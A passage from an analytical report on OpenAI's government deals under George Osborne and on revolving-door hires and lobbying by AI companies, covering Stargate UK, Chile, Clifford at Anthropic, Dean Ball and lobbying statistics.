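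The British government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, blamed the government for "ducking" the copyright question and asked for an AI bill covering the whole economy. OpenAI said it was hiring in the UK and still delivering on its memorandum with the government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. A month earlier, the technology department had admitted that it had run no trials under that memorandum.

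Stargate UK was still on hold in mid-September, and OpenAI had given no restart date when it announced the pause. In October Microsoft withdrew from another Nscale project in Britain, a planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton, in Essex. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that the date for grid power there had slipped to the 2030s. Nscale said it remained committed to the site. The grid delay supports OpenAI's complaint about British energy, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons for pausing Stargate UK.

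The Next Web and Computer Weekly reported the pause of Stargate UK without mentioning Osborne, so his role in the decision, if any, is unknown. Although a former chancellor seems well placed to help with such a project, his contacts could not have shortened the queue for grid connections.

### Toronto and Mark Carney

Osborne went to Toronto for Mark Carney's investment summit on 14 and 15 September, looking for the conditions that OpenAI had found lacking in Britain. The summit drew about 100 of the world's largest investment firms, and Carney hoped to attract a trillion dollars of investment over five years. Osborne told Bloomberg that OpenAI was looking at data-centre partnerships in Canada because of its energy and land (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). He praised Carney's plan for AI adoption as one of the clearer ones from a western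 government.

Osborne recruited Carney from the Bank of Canada in 2012 to run the Bank of England, so Toronto is an example of the networks that worried Stokel-Walker.

This does not prove that Osborne's connection with Carney helped. Carney was looking for investors, so he would have listened to a company that wanted to build data centres even without Osborne, and Canada's power and land would attract OpenAI whoever was in office. Constantin did not report an agreement, or a private discussion between the two men. Two months later, in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, Constantin (2026) still wrote only that Osborne had "courted" Canada.

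### OpenAI for Chile

The agreement with Chile shows how little a country now has to commit to in order to join. Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, signed a memorandum of understanding in November on the sidelines of a conference in California, and OpenAI announced it on the 17th. The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and train civil servants to use it safely. Start-ups may get technical advice and mentoring from OpenAI. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan, and the two sides will decide later what each provides. OpenAI wrote that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment".

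The memorandum omits most of the May 2025 offer. Chile will not host a data centre, give every citizen ChatGPT or invest in Stargate. But the American government is still involved. OpenAI wrote that the US Commerce Department supports the partnership through a programme that promotes American AI exports, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner".

OpenAI can expect to earn money later, since El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage is free but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects. If civil servants have trained on OpenAI's products by then, the company will have an advantage over its competitors before bidding starts. Claudia López, a researcher, warned that future contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. The memorandum gives OpenAI no access to state databases, according to Cooperativa's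 *Datos estatales* (2026), so the safeguards that matter will be in those contracts. Chile may not intend to rely on OpenAI alone, since this was the second AI agreement Lincolao had announced in a week.

Lincolao said that Chile was the first Latin American country to work with OpenAI directly in this way, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). OpenAI had listed Argentina as a partner in January, but both statements can be true if she meant an agreement signed with a government.

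### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI made at least six agreements with governments in 2026, counting each of the four Abu Dhabi deals separately and excluding the education partnerships announced in January.

| Announced | Partner | Content | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Seven countries and Italy's CRUI | AI tools, training and research in education | Unclear |
| May | Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Unclear |
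| November | Abu Dhabi | Four deals covering permits and investments | Unclear |
| November | Chile | Training, start-up support and AI in the science ministry | No |

Only Chile's agreement, which is non-binding, has a clear legal status. Constantin contrasted it with the Abu Dhabi deals, which suggests that those deals contain firmer commitments, but did not say whether they are contracts.

Osborne's personal involvement is clearest in the January expansion, which he announced and pitched to officials, and in the approach to Canada, which had not yet produced an agreement. Constantin mentioned the Maltese, Emirati and Chilean deals without linking Osborne to any of them. As head of the programme, he presumably has some responsibility for all three, but he may not have negotiated them, and his contacts may not have made a difference. The names attached to the Chilean signing were Lincolao's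 and Altman's.

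## Other political hires and the growth of AI lobbying

American technology companies hired politicians and their advisers long before OpenAI hired Osborne. AI companies have since made appointments that raise harder questions than his, because the people they hired had worked on AI policy only months earlier.

### Nick Clegg at Facebook

Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, in the same cabinet as Osborne, and lost his seat in Parliament in 2017. In October 2018 Facebook made him vice president for global affairs and communications. Bloomberg News (2018), in *Facebook hires ex-U.K. deputy PM Nick Clegg*, described the job as running the company's global lobbying. Facebook was in trouble with regulators in several countries over privacy, false news and hate speech. British authorities were investigating how the data of millions of users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a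 consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Clegg had also been a member of the European Parliament and knew the EU's institutions well.

Google had already hired an economic adviser to Barack Obama to run its global policy work, and Facebook's head of policy had worked for George W. Bush. But Clegg was far more senior in politics than either, and City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* calls him "a one-man diplomatic corps" and treats him as the model for later hires, including Osborne.

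Osborne's and Clegg's jobs both involved dealing with many governments at once, but their employers' needs differed. Facebook mainly wanted governments not to act against it, whereas OpenAI also wants land, electricity and contracts from them. Clegg announced in January 2025 that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, and later joined the board of Nscale, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK.

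### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped design much of Britain's AI policy under two prime ministers. For Rishi Sunak he worked on the 2023 AI safety summit and built the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. For Keir Starmer he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He left the unpaid post of prime minister's adviser in 2025, after six months. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, since 2022.

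On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he said people everywhere want "real agency over how this technology is built and used", and that Anthropic took this seriously. He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA.

This created a conflict of interest, because ARIA is one of Anthropic's customers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA holds a commercial licence with the company, as it does with other AI suppliers. ARIA's chair may also see confidential information about the British companies that ARIA funds. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic might want to buy some of those companies, since it had bought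 at least four start-ups that year.

The government had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and would not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage. Anthropic added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). That is a reasonable answer on the licence, but a weaker one on confidential information, because Clifford would still know what he had learned in other ARIA meetings.

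Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected two days after the announcement. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

On 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down so that his new role did not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling on X that no one had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be accurate, since criticism can force someone out without anyone asking them to resign.

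He stayed on because Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). McDonald set stricter conditions for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

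A second committee chair, Liam Byrne, went further in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asking the government to publish its assessment of the conflict and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies. In his reply to Onwurah, McDonald said he had asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest, but he did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. The Next Web found no allegation that Clifford had acted improperly.

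### How Clifford's case differs from Osborne's

Clifford and Osborne have similar jobs, but the revolving-door objection is much stronger in Clifford's case. Osborne had been out of government for more than nine years when OpenAI hired him, and he left before governments had much policy on AI. Clifford had left Downing Street about a year earlier, and ministers were still carrying out the plan he wrote. He presumably knows which parts of it officials doubt and where they might give way. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that taking such knowledge to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

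Their public posts also differ. If Osborne still chairs the British Museum, he could be on both sides of any deal in which the museum buys OpenAI's products or licenses its collections to the company. But the museum does not fund AI research, and its chair has no special insight into the start-ups that compete with OpenAI. Clifford, by contrast, had to manage a supplier relationship and had access to rivals' plans.

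### Dean Ball and the former Biden officials

In the United States, OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former Trump White House official. He worked there from April to August 2025 and was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that tracks officials' moves into industry. The group also credits him with two executive orders, one on faster permits for data centres and one on exports of American AI. OpenAI benefits from both policies, and a Commerce Department export programme supports its agreement with Chile.

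The timing does not suggest that Ball wrote these policies to win a job. He announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, ten months after leaving the White House. In *That Untravell'd World*, he said he had been considering joining an AI company for a few months when OpenAI approached him. His team, Strategic Futures, works on catastrophic risk, AI's effect on jobs and the relationship between AI companies and governments. It drafts legislative proposals and advises on how OpenAI governs itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

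Ball took the job on condition that he could publish his own views without OpenAI's approval. Within two weeks of starting, he was publicly quarrelling with people close to the administration over his prediction that it would eventually discourage the use of Chinese models by making their use a regulatory risk. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was arguing for rules that would benefit his employer. Ball replied that he was not recommending the policy. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the dispute could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. A former insider can therefore damage a company's access as well as improve it, especially if officials take his opinions for the company's.

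The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who had gone to the AI industry. OpenAI had hired the most, with 22, followed by Anthropic with 14 and Meta with nine.

The group's researchers searched for former executive branch staff at AI companies, judged their seniority by title and scope of work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. Their broad definition of the industry includes AI developers, chip makers, defence companies, consultancies, and investment firms with prominent stakes in AI. Many people on the list may have little to do with lobbying. One of the nine at Meta, for example, manages a child safety project.

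The count has an openly political purpose. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that a future Democratic administration should not give senior posts, particularly in AI policy or procurement, to people who have worked for AI companies. This explains why the tracker covers only one party's officials, though it doesn't make the names wrong. The tracker also doesn't compare its figures with other industries or earlier administrations, so it cannot show that AI companies hire officials unusually often. Some of the movement occurred because a change of government puts thousands of experienced people out of work, and the group accepts that cuts under Trump pushed out some officials who had planned to stay.

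### What the lobbying figures count

The hiring coincided with a rise in recorded AI lobbying. Transparency International UK searched official records of meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, and found 42 meetings about AI in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025.

The starting year exaggerates the trend somewhat, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and any minister's diary would contain more about AI three years later. The total also covers every organisation that discussed AI, not only OpenAI and its competitors. But the official records omit a great deal, including most informal contact, so the true number of engagements is almost certainly higher.

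For Scotland, Transparency International UK also looked at what the lobbyists wanted. In 63 per cent of 103 meetings since 2022, they argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and in 9 per cent they discussed its risks. It also cites research by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption on data centres, the policy area closest to Osborne's programme. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 79 per cent of the organisations that lobbied the UK government on data centres were businesses. The records showed only two community groups meeting ministers, and no environmental organisations.

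A large business majority is unsurprising, since businesses build data centres. The absence of environmental groups is more notable, given how much power these sites use. It may mean that ministers turned the groups away, that the groups never asked to meet them, or that they dealt with civil servants instead.

Counts like these measure only part of a company's access to government. Half an hour with a junior minister counts the same as a private dinner with the chancellor. The counts do not show who asked for the meeting, what anyone said or whether the minister would have made the same decision anyway. A company that already has the government's support may seek fewer meetings than one that is losing an argument. To show influence, a researcher would have to trace a particular policy change to a particular request.

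American lobbying records show spending rather than meetings. OpenAI spent just under $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). It spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, including $1.02 million in the first quarter, its highest quarterly figure until then. The group lists a further $660,000 that OpenAI paid to outside lobbying firms in those six months, though the two amounts may overlap. Anthropic spent more in the same period, $3.53 million, despite having hired fewer former Biden officials. These sums are small for companies of this size, and they exclude political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI. OpenAI says it does not direct the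 fund.

### Consultants and policy proposals

OpenAI had hired political help in Britain before it hired Osborne. In 2024 it was a client of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm that the Labour politician Peter Mandelson co-founded and partly owned, according to Briefly's *UK signed deals with US firms that were clients of Mandelson lobbying*, a digest of a Guardian report. Starmer later made Mandelson ambassador to Washington, and OpenAI signed its memorandum with the UK in July 2025. It is fair to ask whether the firm's work led to the agreement, but this sequence does not show that it did. The public could find out about the work because Global Counsel, as a consultancy, had to declare OpenAI as a client on the lobbying register, which does not cover employees such as Osborne.

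OpenAI also proposes laws that would govern it. On 9 September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. The rules would require common tests, independent assessment and incident reports, and would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

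Rules of this kind would put real obligations on OpenAI and exempt small competitors, so they do not fit the common suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep others out. OpenAI still has an interest in the details. The Revolving Door Project says the company has pushed for federal law to override state laws, and that its involvement helped weaken bills in New York and California.

Anthropic also uses consultants and donations. In the first half of 2026 it paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. One of them, Ballard Partners, has links to Trump. In May Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. The Revolving Door Project suggests the donation is connected to actions by attorneys general of both parties against AI companies over harm to users, but offers no evidence that it changed any of them. Anthropic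 and OpenAI have both pushed for faster federal permits for data centres.

### Why the companies hire politicians

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the debate on the revolving door wrongly treats it as a single practice. Defenders say that former regulators help companies comply with the rules, while critics fear that officials come to share the industry's outlook. The hires described here support their argument, because the people and jobs vary so much.

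| Hire | Time since government post | Most relevant public work | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg, Facebook, 2018 | 3 years and 5 months | Deputy prime minister | Global lobbying and communications |
| Osborne, OpenAI, 2025 | 9 years and 5 months | Chancellor of the exchequer | Partnerships with governments |
| Ball, OpenAI, 2026 | 10 months | US AI Action Plan | AI policy and internal governance |
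| Clifford, Anthropic, 2026 | About a year; still chair of ARIA | UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | Relations with governments outside North America |

If the companies mainly want government customers and sites for data centres, they would put former politicians in charge of deals and send them where there is electricity, land or a public budget. Osborne's job closely fits this explanation, as does his approach to Mark Carney's government in Canada. Some less famous hires fit too. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the American government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. If the explanation is right, the hires should also lead to more deals, but there is little evidence of this. OpenAI paused Stargate UK three months after Osborne started, and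 his part in most of the later agreements is unclear. The explanation also doesn't account for Clegg or Ball, whose jobs were not in sales.

A company that wants to shape regulation would be expected to hire people who know the current rules and the officials writing them, and to spend more on lobbying at the same time. Ball's hiring and the rise in OpenAI's American lobbying spending fit this pattern, as does Clegg's appointment when regulators were increasing pressure on Facebook. Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer in August 2026, during disputes with Washington over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). Clifford could help shape regulation as well as serve the commercial purpose.

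Osborne is a poor choice if the main aim is to influence British rules on AI. His party is in opposition, and others know AI policy far better. He talks about regulation in public, and a country that builds its services on ChatGPT may become more sympathetic to OpenAI's views, but both look like secondary benefits of the job.

City AM argues that the companies are also hiring people for their knowledge of how government works. If so, they should hire capable officials unknown to the public and people who cannot lobby, and they have hired both. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the office that ran the American government's subsidies for chip factories, and that experience is clearly useful to a company that builds data centres. Anthropic hired Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, while both were under two-year bans on lobbying the UK government. It must have wanted something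 from them besides immediate access to Whitehall, although that could include their prestige, their contacts abroad or their usefulness once the bans ended.

The commercial explanation fits Osborne best, with his knowledge of government as a further reason to choose him. His knowledge and access are hard to separate because he gained both in the same job. But OpenAI could have learned how a treasury assesses an investment from a retired Treasury official. A former chancellor can also get a meeting with a finance minister or a head of government, which matters most to a company trying to sign agreements with dozens of countries.
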